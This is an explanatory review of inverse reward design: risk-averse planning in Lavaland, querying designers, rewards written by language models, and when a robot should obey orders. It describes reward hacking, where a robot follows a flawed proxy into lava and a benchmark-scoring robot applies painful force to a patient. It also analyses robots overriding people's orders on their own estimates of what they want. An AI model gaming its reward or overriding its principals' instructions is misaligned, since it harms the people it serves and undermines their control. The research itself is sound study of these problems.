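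Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a preliminary comparison that the per-step rule was substantially more robust, and they suspect this is why. If so, the advantage comes from coping better with a small sample and might shrink with a better one. The per-step rule also makes planning easier. It gives every square a fixed score, so the robot can use ordinary planning methods, while the whole-route rule needs a different technique based on linear programming.

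### Worse than what?

The additive constants that a proxy leaves undetermined don't affect a planner that maximizes average reward across the candidates, because a constant shifts its estimate of every route equally. In worst-case planning, a large negative constant can decide which candidate counts as the worst. Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to see why. The sampling method let the constants drift at random, and they often determined the minimum more than the real differences in reward did.

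The way an engineer measures a feature can cause the same trouble. Suppose a single feature has the value 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, and its weight is either 2 or −1. The engineer then moves the zero point by 3, and the values become 0 and −2.

| Feature values | Action 1 | Action 2 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 6 or −3 | 2 or −1 | Action 2 |
| 0 and −2 | 0 or 0 | −4 or 2 | Action 1 |

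The worst-case planner now chooses the other action, even though the actions have not changed. If the two weights are equally likely, an average planner chooses action 1 both times. More generally, a worst-case planner chooses whichever of two actions has its features set to zero, unless the other action is better under every candidate.

The remedy is to choose a reference point that must have the same value under every candidate, and to measure every route against it. For each candidate w, the robot subtracts a reference value c(w) from the route's reward before looking for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points.

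- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives it a value of zero. A robot that is very unsure about everything else then tries to stay where it is.
- **The training feature counts.** The reference is φ_v, the average feature counts that the proxy leads to in the training environment. When unsure, the robot tries to reproduce those counts.
- **The other available trajectories.** The reference is the logarithm of the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories, which roughly measures how much reward is on offer under w. The robot then looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

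The choice can affect whether the robot enters the lava. The table below applies the whole-route rule to the worked example, assuming the starting square contains no dirt, grass or lava. The training route had 6 dirt squares, and C and D are the only trajectories available on the new map.

| Reference point | Worst case for C | Worst case for D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −11 | −8 | D |
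| Training feature counts | −5 | −2 | D |
| Other trajectories | −3.05 | −5.01 | C |

The robot crosses the lava when it uses the other trajectories as its reference. Going round would lose 5 points if lava is harmless, more than the 3 points that crossing would lose if lava is harmful. The rule comes close to minimising the largest possible *regret*, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best available route. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't always keep the robot out of the lava.

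In the preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it would have taken in training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. Standing still would be a safe fallback for a household robot in the middle of a tidy room, but not for a car on a motorway. Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that "you have to say what to do in that case", because the robot can't work it out from a posterior that doesn't determine the answer.

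Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, found a similar effect with a different planning method. Their robot saw one demonstration on a grid of red and white squares. The demonstrator kept to white squares and left by the exit, so the robot could not tell how bad red was. When the robot planned for the worst cases in absolute terms, it took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty, which made a long walk over them risky. When it planned for the worst cases relative to the demonstrator's performance, it avoided red completely.

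### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on Alice's problem in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The maps are random, but squares of the same kind tend to cluster. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, so they add lava but keep the same ratio of dirt to grass.

In two of the experiment's four conditions, the robot's features directly indicated the terrain type, and the researchers picked the proxy at random.

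The *side-effect* condition was a larger version of the worked example. The robot had one indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava, which did not appear on the training map.

The *reward-hacking* condition gave the robot two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test map the first registered lava as a target and the second registered it as grass. If the proxy reward relied on the first sensor, a robot that followed it literally would head for the lava whenever it was closer than a real target. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the designer might just as well have meant the second sensor, since both would have produced the same behaviour in training. If a target is worth 10 points and grass is worth −4, a lava square is worth 10 using the first sensor and −4 using the second, while a real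 target is worth 10 using either. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore goes to the real target.

Real robots rarely have a ready-made indicator for something their designers forgot, so the other two conditions had no indicator for lava. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give a target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In the *raw-observation* condition, the researchers took 1,000 samples of these three terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers. In the *classifier* condition, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned a reward to each label.

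A robot can be unsure about lava even though it has no concept of lava. Three familiar terrains only slightly constrain the 50 weights used to score a square. Many different sets of weights give nearly the right scores to dirt, grass and target but widely different scores to a square whose 50 numbers follow another pattern.

The researchers measured how often a literal robot touched lava, compared with robots that used either of the two approximations to the posterior, the sampled constant and the one borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning. They report that inverse reward design with risk-averse planning reduced contact with lava in both simpler conditions. The results with raw observations were similar. The classifier condition was much harder for every robot. The literal robot did worse there because a test map had several lava squares, and the classifier was fairly likely to label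 at least one of them a target. The other robots did worse because they had to use a reward that was linear in the raw numbers to explain behaviour based on labels, and work out their uncertainty at the same time.

The paper shows these results only in a bar chart. The vertical axis stops at 0.4 for the two simpler conditions, so even the literal robot must have stayed off the lava in more than half of those runs. The axis stops at 0.8 for the two harder conditions.

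The experiments show that the inference can be uncertain about the right thing, even without an indicator for it. They provide less evidence about whether the robot remained useful. A robot that never moved would have a perfect score, and the paper doesn't report how often the robots reached a target or how far they travelled. The experiments also didn't include a robot that used the posterior but planned for the average, so the results don't separate the effect of the inference from that of the planning rule. The researchers chose the planning rule by testing the options on the feature sets of the two simpler conditions, which probably inflates the results there. No human designer took part, so the experiments don't test whether the designer model describes real people.

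### The pot of gold

The most obvious objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, is that a robot that avoids unforeseen lava will also avoid an unforeseen pot of gold. Suppose the two new squares on route C are equally likely to be both worth +10 or both worth −5. The route is then worth either 19 or −11, an average of 4. A worst-case planner still takes route D, which is worth −8, and gives up 12 points on average.

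No planning rule alone can fix this, because the robot has the same information about the gold as it had about the lava, which is that the designer never considered it. With a bolder rule, the robot will collect more gold but also enter more lava. It needs more evidence to tell the two apart, and the authors expect asking the designer to be the key way to get it. Until the robot can ask, the best trade-off depends on how bad a mistake would be.

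Brown and colleagues make this argument with two machines that meet something new. A self-driving car that detects a strange object in the road should treat it as a hazard. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to fear, and it would be silly for it to avoid a patch of red flooring in case it was lava. Excessive caution isn't always harmless in a car either, since the car might never merge onto a busy motorway. They propose that the robot should maximise a mixture:

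λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

The *conditional value at risk* is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. With λ = 1 the robot plans for the average over all cases, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst ones. In the original lava example, route C has an average value of −11 over the worst 10% of the posterior, so the robot goes round the lava when λ is below about 0.66.

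Brown and colleagues tried this on a factory whose machines wear out. Replacing parts had a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing cost little on average but was occasionally very expensive, especially for older machines. A planner with λ = 1 never replaced anything. Lower values of λ slightly reduced expected reward but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases. This is encouraging, but somebody still has to choose λ, because the posterior does not determine it.

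Too much caution can keep a robot from pursuing its goal. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared several planners on 12-by-12 grids while the robot was still learning the true reward from simulated answers. Some planners scored each step by the lowest reward among 10 or 100 sampled candidates. Using more samples makes this method more cautious, because the worst of 100 candidates is usually lower than the worst of 10. Other planners took the average reward and subtracted its variance, multiplied by either 1 or 100. The variance penalty of 1 gave the best combination of high reward and low uncertainty. The planners with 100 samples or a penalty of 100 tended to keep the robot close to where it started. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", because the robot gives so much weight to certainty that it ignores its goal.

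Penalising variance also has a flaw that the worst-case rules avoid. Liampas notes that if the penalty is large enough, a robot may prefer an action it knows to be harmful. Suppose one action is worth −1 or −11 with equal probability, which gives an average of −6 and a variance of 25. Another is worth −50 for certain. If the robot subtracts twice the variance, the uncertain action scores −56, so the robot chooses the certain loss. A worst-case planner compares −11 with −50 and chooses the uncertain action.

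How much reward a robot loses by being cautious also depends on the quality of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues used 100 random 8-by-8 grids and gave the robot five short demonstrations on each. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best possible behaviour earned 100. With a high-quality posterior from a slow sampling method, caution did not reduce true reward: planning for the worst 10% of cases earned 75.8, and planning for the average earned 75.4. With their own faster approximation, the cautious robot earned 66.9 against 70.8, and its performance in the worst 10% of cases hardly improved. The errors on these figures are about two points either way, so the difference is suggestive at best.

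The same experiment included a policy that was optimal under the true reward. This policy looked risky under the robot's high-quality posterior, averaging −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the optimal policy crossed squares that the robot knew little about. A risk-averse robot avoids such squares, even though many of them are safe.

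### Is the robot avoiding the unfamiliar?

The robot avoids things whose value differs across its candidate rewards. These are often things far from its training, and in one case the two are exactly the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their results as creating "generic incentives to avoid unseen or novel states", which is true of Lavaland but isn't quite what the method does.

Suppose the robot has learned nothing and treats every set of weights as possible, provided that their sizes add up to no more than 1. It uses the training feature counts as its reference. The worst candidate for a route then puts all its weight on the feature whose count differs most from training, with whichever sign makes the difference look bad. The worst-case score is therefore

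−max_i |φ_i(ξ) − φ_v,i|

where i runs over the features. This robot does avoid whatever is far from training. It is also rather stupid. The training route in the worked example had 6 dirt squares, so a new route with only 1 dirt square scores −5, and an 8-square route scores −2. The robot would choose the longer walk simply because it is more familiar. Brown and colleagues tested a planner of this kind on their red and white grid. It kept off the red squares, but it tried so hard to match the demonstrator's feature counts that it behaved erratically and didn't always finish quickly.

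A posterior corrects this because all three candidates in the worked example subtract 1 point for each square of dirt, so a robot that uses them prefers the 1-square route, however unusual it is. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern for robots that learn from demonstrations. If such a robot measures its performance against the demonstrator's, it imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward and tries to do better where it is confident.

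Novelty detection instead checks whether an input resembles the training data. A novelty detector might flag a patch of ground that is half dirt and half grass if the training maps never contained one. But if the robot's features describe the patch as half a unit of each, every candidate reward function that gives dirt −1 and grass −4 must give the patch −2.5. The robot can cross because those candidates all give the patch the same reward.

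The opposite case is more worrying if the robot relies on novelty alone. Suppose the training map had a pond in a far corner, away from any sensible route. A novelty detector would classify the pond as familiar because the robot has seen it many times, but the designer's choice of proxy gives almost no evidence about how bad the pond is. For example, suppose the worked example also had a third proxy, which sends the robot over 10 dirt squares and 2 pond squares, and the true weights for dirt and grass were −1 and −4. The probability of the designer's actual choice is 0.844 if the penalty for the pond is 1 point a square, and 0.881 if it is 100 points a square. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up 51% confident that the penalty is 100 points. A worst-case planner would rightly avoid the pond, even though it had seen the pond every day in training.

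An *impact penalty* addresses a third question, how much the robot changes its surroundings. Liampas cites a version by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that compares the present state with a baseline and penalises unwanted departures from it. Driving across lava doesn't change the lava, so this penalty would not stop the robot unless it also counted damage to the robot. A simple impact penalty would, however, penalise a robot lawnmower for every blade of grass it cut, even if the designer had tested it on lawns and all the candidate reward functions therefore rewarded mowing.

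Impact penalties have an advantage over risk-averse planning when the robot's features are incomplete. If no feature records whether a vase is broken, all the candidate reward functions score a broken vase the same as an intact one, so a risk-averse planner won't avoid knocking it over. A penalty that compares the whole state of the room before and after could still detect the damage.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation presents inverse reward design as one way to implement impact avoidance. When the robot compares its routes with the feature counts from training, those counts serve as a baseline, and the robot is penalized for departures that a designer might plausibly object to. When asked on the AXRP podcast whether his method suited the problem of side effects, Hadfield-Menell said he thought it did for some definitions of a side effect, but he did not want to rule out solutions that don't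 use inverse reward design.

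## Asking the designer for more evidence

A finished reward function shows which behaviour the designer thought best in the training environment, but gives little evidence about how she would rank the alternatives. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a robot assistant that books flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first proxy subtracts 1 point per dollar, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty of 5 points per stop, the assistant switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one.

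Suppose these were the flights in the training environment.

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Final proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −11 | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −7 | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 | −13 |

The $7 flight comes first in both columns. But if the assistant must later choose between a $5 overnight flight and a $7 daytime one, both nonstop, it will book the overnight flight, because the proxy gives that flight −5 and the daytime one −7. Their true rewards are −8 and −7.

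Inverse reward design couldn't resolve the assistant's doubt about whether Alice minds overnight flights. Suppose she chose among three proxies, each leading to a different flight, and the assistant initially thinks it equally likely that she would pay $3 or nothing to avoid flying overnight. With β = 1, the probability of her final choice is 0.94 if she minds flying overnight and 0.98 if she doesn't, so the assistant's confidence that she minds falls only from 50% to 49%.

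### Choosing between bad rewards

In Active Inverse Reward Design, proposed by Mindermann and colleagues, the robot shows the designer a small set of candidate rewards and asks which would work best in the training environment. After each answer, it updates its posterior using the same designer model as before and asks another question.

Alice's choice can be informative even when all the candidates are bad. Suppose the assistant offers her two rewards that both leave out stops. The first subtracts 1 point per dollar and would lead the assistant to book the $6 flight. The second also subtracts 3 points for an overnight flight and would lead it to book the $8 one. Alice wants neither flight, but she slightly prefers the $8 one, which is worth −13 to her, while the $6 one is worth −14. If she didn't mind flying overnight, she would prefer the $6 flight by 2 points. So when she picks the second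 reward, the assistant's confidence that she minds overnight flights rises from 49% to 85%.

A perfectly reliable designer who chooses once from the full set of proxies reveals only which one is best. If she compares them two at a time, she can eventually reveal the whole ranking. With five proxies, her answers can then distinguish between 120 possible rankings, instead of only 5 possible winners. Small sets also make the inference require less computation, because the constant Z(w) is calculated over only the proxies on offer.

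### Which question to ask

The robot chooses the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The expected gain is

H(answer) − the average over candidate true rewards w of H(answer | w)

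where H is entropy and the average uses the robot's current probabilities. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the designer will answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward, which reflects only her own unreliability.

In the flight example, the assistant expects Alice to choose the second reward with probability 0.42, so the first term is 0.98 bits. If it knew how she felt about overnight flights, its remaining uncertainty about her answer would average 0.68 bits. This is the second term, and subtracting it gives an expected information gain of 0.30 bits. Without the second term, the assistant would prefer to offer two rewards that both book the $7 flight. Alice would be equally likely to choose either, so her answer would have an entropy of one bit, but the assistant would learn nothing from it.

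Comparing every possible question is impractical because there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each question one reward at a time, adding whichever reward raises the expected gain most. This takes only a few hundred evaluations.

They also propose *feature queries*, in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the robot fixes the others at values that make her answer as informative as possible. Alice might move a slider for overnight flights and watch which flight the assistant books. Because the other weights are fixed, she can judge the resulting behaviour in a specific situation without knowing the right trade-off in the abstract.

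### Results with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks. In one, the robot chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid of walls and 20 "hot" or "cold" objects, trying to stay near the hot objects and away from the cold. A program answered 20 questions in each run. The robot learned in one training environment. The researchers then measured its regret in 100 others when it planned for the average of its posterior.

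The first comparison used randomly chosen sets of different sizes. Full inverse reward design corresponds to the largest possible set, and the researchers repeated it 20 times, although a designer would normally go through it only once. Larger sets did better on the first question because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training. Smaller sets overtook the full method after as few as five questions, because the remaining uncertainty was about how the designer ranked the worse options.

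Questions chosen by information gain worked substantially better than random ones, and the advantage grew as fewer uncertainties remained, because a random question was then less likely to address one. Building each question's set of rewards one reward at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets. Feature queries were effective even with only one adjustable weight. They also let the robot learn a true reward that included hundreds of interactions between features, even though every proxy reward in the questions was a simple weighted sum. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident but performed badly.

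These results show that the questions contain the right information, but they don't show that people can answer them. The simulated designer followed the exact formula the robot assumed, with the same β of 0.5, and was as reliable with large sets as with small ones. A real person might find it hard to choose between two flights she would never book, and harder still to compare two bad policies for a household robot.

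As with a single proxy, the designer's answers provide no information about lava when the training map has none. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments to address it.

### One reward for each environment

Adding environments makes a designer's work harder if a single reward function has to work in all of them, because a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them.

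To combine proxies written for different maps, the robot uses the designer model to consider how each proxy would make it behave on its own map. It then multiplies the probabilities of the proxies, assuming that they all serve one true reward. Averaging the weights would not work. Suppose Alice has one map with dirt and grass, for which she writes weights of −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava. For a second map, with dirt and lava, she uses bigger numbers and writes −10 for dirt, 0 for grass and −1,000 for lava. The average penalises dirt by 5.5 points and grass by only 1.5, so the robot would prefer grass to dirt, although Alice wants the opposite. With the designer model, the first map instead provides evidence about grass and the second about lava.

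Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, once separately for each map and once jointly for all five. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average than designing them jointly and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also found separate design much easier, and in the grid study they gave it an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for joint design.

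Part of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, the researchers treated each person's joint reward as evidence and inferred a posterior from it. This improved the joint rewards, but the separate rewards still had significantly lower regret in both studies.

The separate method's advantage depends on how the features are spread across the environments. In another grid study with five kinds of terrain, the separate method did better when each map contained three or four of them. It did about as well as the joint method when every map contained all five, because the designer then had to balance all five on every map anyway. The two methods also tied when each map had only two kinds, which made both tasks easy. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in ease of use remained significant.

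The separate method saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although it still led to lower regret overall.

In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the trajectory that the true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it. This gave everyone the same goal and let the researchers measure regret, but it removed a large part of a real designer's job, which is deciding what good behaviour looks like. A real designer may forget about lava when making that decision.

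### Letting the robot propose the environment

Someone still has to choose the environments. The maker of a self-driving car may have millions of miles of recorded traffic and no way of checking them all. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot searches for the situations that would be most useful to show the designer. She writes a reward for a few environments, and the robot infers a posterior over the true reward. It then draws a random set of new environments, estimates the information gain from each, and shows her the one with the highest estimate. She either revises her reward so that it works in all the environments so far or writes a separate one for the new environment.

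An environment is informative if the rewards that the robot still considers plausible would lead to clearly different behaviour there. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the lava weight in the earlier example is −1 or −5. On the map where it can cross two lava squares or go round over eight dirt squares, crossing is better if the weight is −1, and the detour is better if it is −5. With β = 0.5, a designer choosing between a proxy for each route would pick the detour 8% of the time if the weight is −1 and 82% of the time if it is −5. If the detour were 20 squares long, she would nearly always choose to cross under either weight, and the robot would learn almost nothing. Informative environments therefore also tend to be ones where the current reward fails, although the robot isn't searching for failures directly.

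The search takes a lot of computation because, for every candidate environment, the robot must plan once for each reward in its sample of the posterior. He and Dragan reduce this somewhat by looking only one question ahead and by assuming, when they estimate the gain, that the designer's next proxy would be the true reward.

They tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other vehicles and control effort. With simulated designers, choosing environments by information gain led to lower regret than choosing them at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash.

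The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they personally preferred. Each sequence had four rounds. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The rewards experts designed with the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations on average.

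Searching for environments where the car breaks one of the seven rules would be simpler, but He and Dragan argue that it would miss subtler failures, and their examples support this. In several of the environments that experts rated as the worst failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision and broke no rule. Tailgating doesn't break any of the rules either.

The robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. For example, it can ask Alice about lava she hasn't thought of only if the simulator contains lava. He and Dragan note that if the real world differs drastically from the environments available during development, the car may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

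### Asking while the robot is in use

Liampas avoids this dependence on a simulator by using environments the robot encounters in actual use. The robot collects these environments into batches, asks the designer about each batch, and carries the updated posterior forward to the next. It plans in a risk-averse way until it has the answers, so a robot that encounters lava for the first time can stay away from it and ask about it later.

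For each question, the robot offers one set of candidate rewards, and the designer picks the best candidate separately for each environment in the batch. In simulation, a version of Active Inverse Reward Design with one training environment came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of five environments, the robot identified it after 6 questions, and with batches of ten, after one. Since each question needs an answer for every environment, the designer would have given 30 answers with batches of five and 10 with batches of ten. Both are still fewer than 50, but Liampas chose questions using a method that needs little computation, and the original method might have done better with one that needs more.

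Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch. The posterior then did not converge on any reward, because a candidate that was best in one environment could be worst in another. In a separate test, new features appeared with each batch, and the robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best possible performance.

| Method | What the person does | What the robot computes | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
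| Small sets of candidates (Mindermann and colleagues) | Picks the best of a few rewards, or sets a few weights | Information gain of each question | Simulated designers |
| One reward per environment (Ratner and colleagues) | Writes a reward for each environment | One posterior from all the rewards | 30 and 60 people in the main studies |
| Proposed environments (He and Dragan) | Revises or writes a reward for each new environment | Information gain of each environment | Simulated designers and 14 experts |
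| Batches from use (Liampas) | Picks the best reward in every environment of a batch | Information gain over the batch, and a cautious plan | Simulated designers |

Neither of the two studies with real people checked the robot's inferences against people's own goals. Ratner and colleagues could measure regret because they supplied the goal. The experts in the driving study had their own goals, so nobody could check how closely the robot's posterior matched them.

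### Is information the right thing to maximise?

Learning more about the reward does not always help a robot choose actions. If a robot already knows that each square of lava has a reward between −50 and −100, learning the exact figure could greatly reduce its uncertainty without changing any route it would take. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about robots that ask for demonstrations, and recommends choosing questions for what they reveal about the best policy rather than about the reward. Information about the reward is still the right target when someone wants to know the reward itself, for example in a study of human preferences.

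A series of questions can also fail as a whole even if each question scores well. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes training a language model to play games such as Twenty Questions. The training rewards information gain at every turn and adds a separate reward for a correct final guess, because the model also has to learn when it knows enough to stop asking. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses the same Bayesian approach to choose questions that a language model asks a user in ordinary language.

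*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses strict constraints instead of probabilities. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the method chooses questions that cut the remaining region roughly in half. The number of questions needed is at most proportional to n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ grows with the precision required, so doubling the precision adds only a limited number of questions per feature. The guarantee assumes the person never makes a mistake, and the work is purely theoretical so far.

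People may also not know what to look at when they compare two trajectories. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations and identified which features the person neglected. For example, someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the cup, discards what it inferred about distance, and treats every weight for distance as equally plausible. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it to ask about distance, and it tells the person that it is unsure about that feature.

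In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence improved performance after five questions by an average of 13.0% across 20 set-ups, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify it. They also gave participants the goals, as Ratner and colleagues had.

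A drawback of the explanations is that a person who attends only to distance doesn't reveal how much distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance improved over the first few questions and then declined. One participant likewise wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

### When a language model writes the candidates

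In a growing line of work, a language model writes the candidate rewards as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes several rewards, a learning algorithm trains a robot on each, and the model revises the reward that worked best. In one run of a system called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task, and the trained robots' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

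This resembles Active Inverse Reward Design in its small sets of candidates and repeated choices, but the designer is often not involved. Eureka picks the best candidate using a benchmark's own measure of success, which someone must already have written. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the generated rewards as hypotheses, but it too tests them against a task measure and doesn't ask anyone what they want. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) samples many rewards from the model and considers a component uncertain if it appears in few of them. This can reveal inconsistency between samples, but not something that every sample leaves out, such as lava.

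*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes one system that includes a person when designing rewards for a racing game. A language model writes the rewards, and a second model that can interpret video compares the trained drivers in pairs. A person then gives feedback on the best driver, and the cycle repeats. This takes little of the person's time, but she comments only on the best driver, so the system doesn't learn much from her about how she would rank the others.

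*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that comes closer to asking about things missing from the environment, such as lava. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and list measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The system then invents outcomes by choosing a value for each feature, and asks which of two is better. It picks pairs that the plausible rewards rank differently and that differ in at most two features, which keeps the comparison easy to follow.

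These outcomes are imaginary, so nobody has to build an environment that contains them. Alice could say whether she would rather the robot crossed three squares of lava or twenty of dirt, even if none of her maps contained lava. One of the models would still have to suggest lava as a feature. In tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving, the resulting rewards ranked outcomes much more accurately than rewards a language model wrote directly from a detailed description. The answers came from a known true reward or from another language model, so we don't yet know how well people can judge such abstract comparisons.

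Showing people real behaviour also has limits. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and judged whether they had completed their tasks. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 for simple manipulation but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. One of those robots scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a designer comparing two such robots would need force measurements as well as the footage.

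## When a robot should follow an order

An order arrives when the robot is about to act, so the robot has to decide at once whether to carry it out, whereas a designer can take her time comparing candidate rewards. Milli and colleagues modelled the robot's decision as a series of rounds. In each round, the person orders one of the available actions, and the robot takes either that action or a different one. The robot learns about the person's true reward only from these orders, some of which are mistaken because she is noisily rational.

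Most of the analysis assumes that nothing in one round affects the next, so the robot has no reason to experiment. It also assumes that the person's orders depend only on the present situation and her true reward, so she never repeats an order more firmly because the robot ignored it.

The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it does what she ordered. Its *autonomy advantage* is the expected extra true reward it earns by acting on its own estimate instead of following the order:

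Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. When a robot obeys, it gets exactly the reward of the ordered action, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

### Coffee or tea

Suppose a woman wants coffee every morning, and her robot can bring coffee or tea. She orders coffee 80% of the time and tea, by mistake, the other 20%. The right drink is worth 1 point to her and the wrong one is worth 0, which makes her noise level τ about 0.72. The robot knows that she wants the same drink every day but not which one, and it initially assigns each drink a probability of 50%.

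On the first morning, the robot brings whatever she orders. On the second, her two orders either agree or cancel out, and the robot obeys again if it settles ties in favour of the latest order. On the third, it can disobey her, because two matching earlier orders outweigh a different new one.

| Her three orders | Probability | Third order | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee on the third morning and at least once before | 76.8% | Obeyed | Right |
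| Tea on the third morning and at least once before | 7.2% | Obeyed | Wrong |
| Coffee, coffee, tea | 12.8% | Disobeyed | Right |
| Tea, tea, coffee | 3.2% | Disobeyed | Wrong |

A robot that follows the majority therefore brings the right drink 89.6% of the time and obeys the third order 84% of the time. A blindly obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time, so the autonomy advantage is 9.6 percentage points. This advantage comes entirely from the last two rows, where the robot corrects a mistake on 12.8% of third mornings and overrides a correct order on 3.2%.

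After five orders, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. In the long run, the robot always brings coffee, so it follows only the orders that are right. Its obedience falls to 80%, and its advantage approaches 20 points.

The robot's advantage can grow larger when the person is less reliable, but it takes longer to build. If she ordered correctly only 60% of the time, the advantage would be 4.8 points after three orders, although it could eventually reach 40. It would overtake the advantage with the more reliable person at about the 17th order. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

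### Why the optimal robot sometimes disobeys

The first theorem is that a robot acting on its posterior does at least as well, in expectation, as one that obeys blindly. This is because the robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is one of its options.

The proof is short because it makes strong assumptions. "In expectation" means on average over the robot's own beliefs, which match reality only if its prior and its model of the person are correct. Even then, the robot can be wrong in a particular case, as when it brings tea after two mistaken orders.

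The optimal robot is blindly obedient only if the person is fully rational. If she never makes mistakes, each order rules out every possible reward under which a different action would have been better. The latest order is therefore best under every reward that remains, so the robot follows it. If she does make mistakes, and the robot's prior allows for her true reward, the robot eventually learns what she wants and stops following the mistaken orders.

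A full posterior can take a lot of computation, but a robot can instead use any estimate that converges on the true reward. Milli and colleagues prove that, in the long run, such a robot also reaches the largest possible autonomy advantage and obeys only optimal orders. Until the estimate converges, the robot's behavior depends on which estimate it uses.

They recommend the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, ignoring any prior. A robot that uses it will obey any first order that some possible preference would make best. Suppose some weights make the ordered action best. As those weights are scaled up, the order's probability rises toward 1. (The robot has to cap the size of the weights, or there would be no best estimate.) If the cap is high enough, the estimated weights give the order a probability above one half. No other action can then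 be more probable, so the ordered action is best under the robot's estimate.

The exception is an order that no preference could justify, such as an order to take the middle action in the earlier example, where the three actions have feature counts (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

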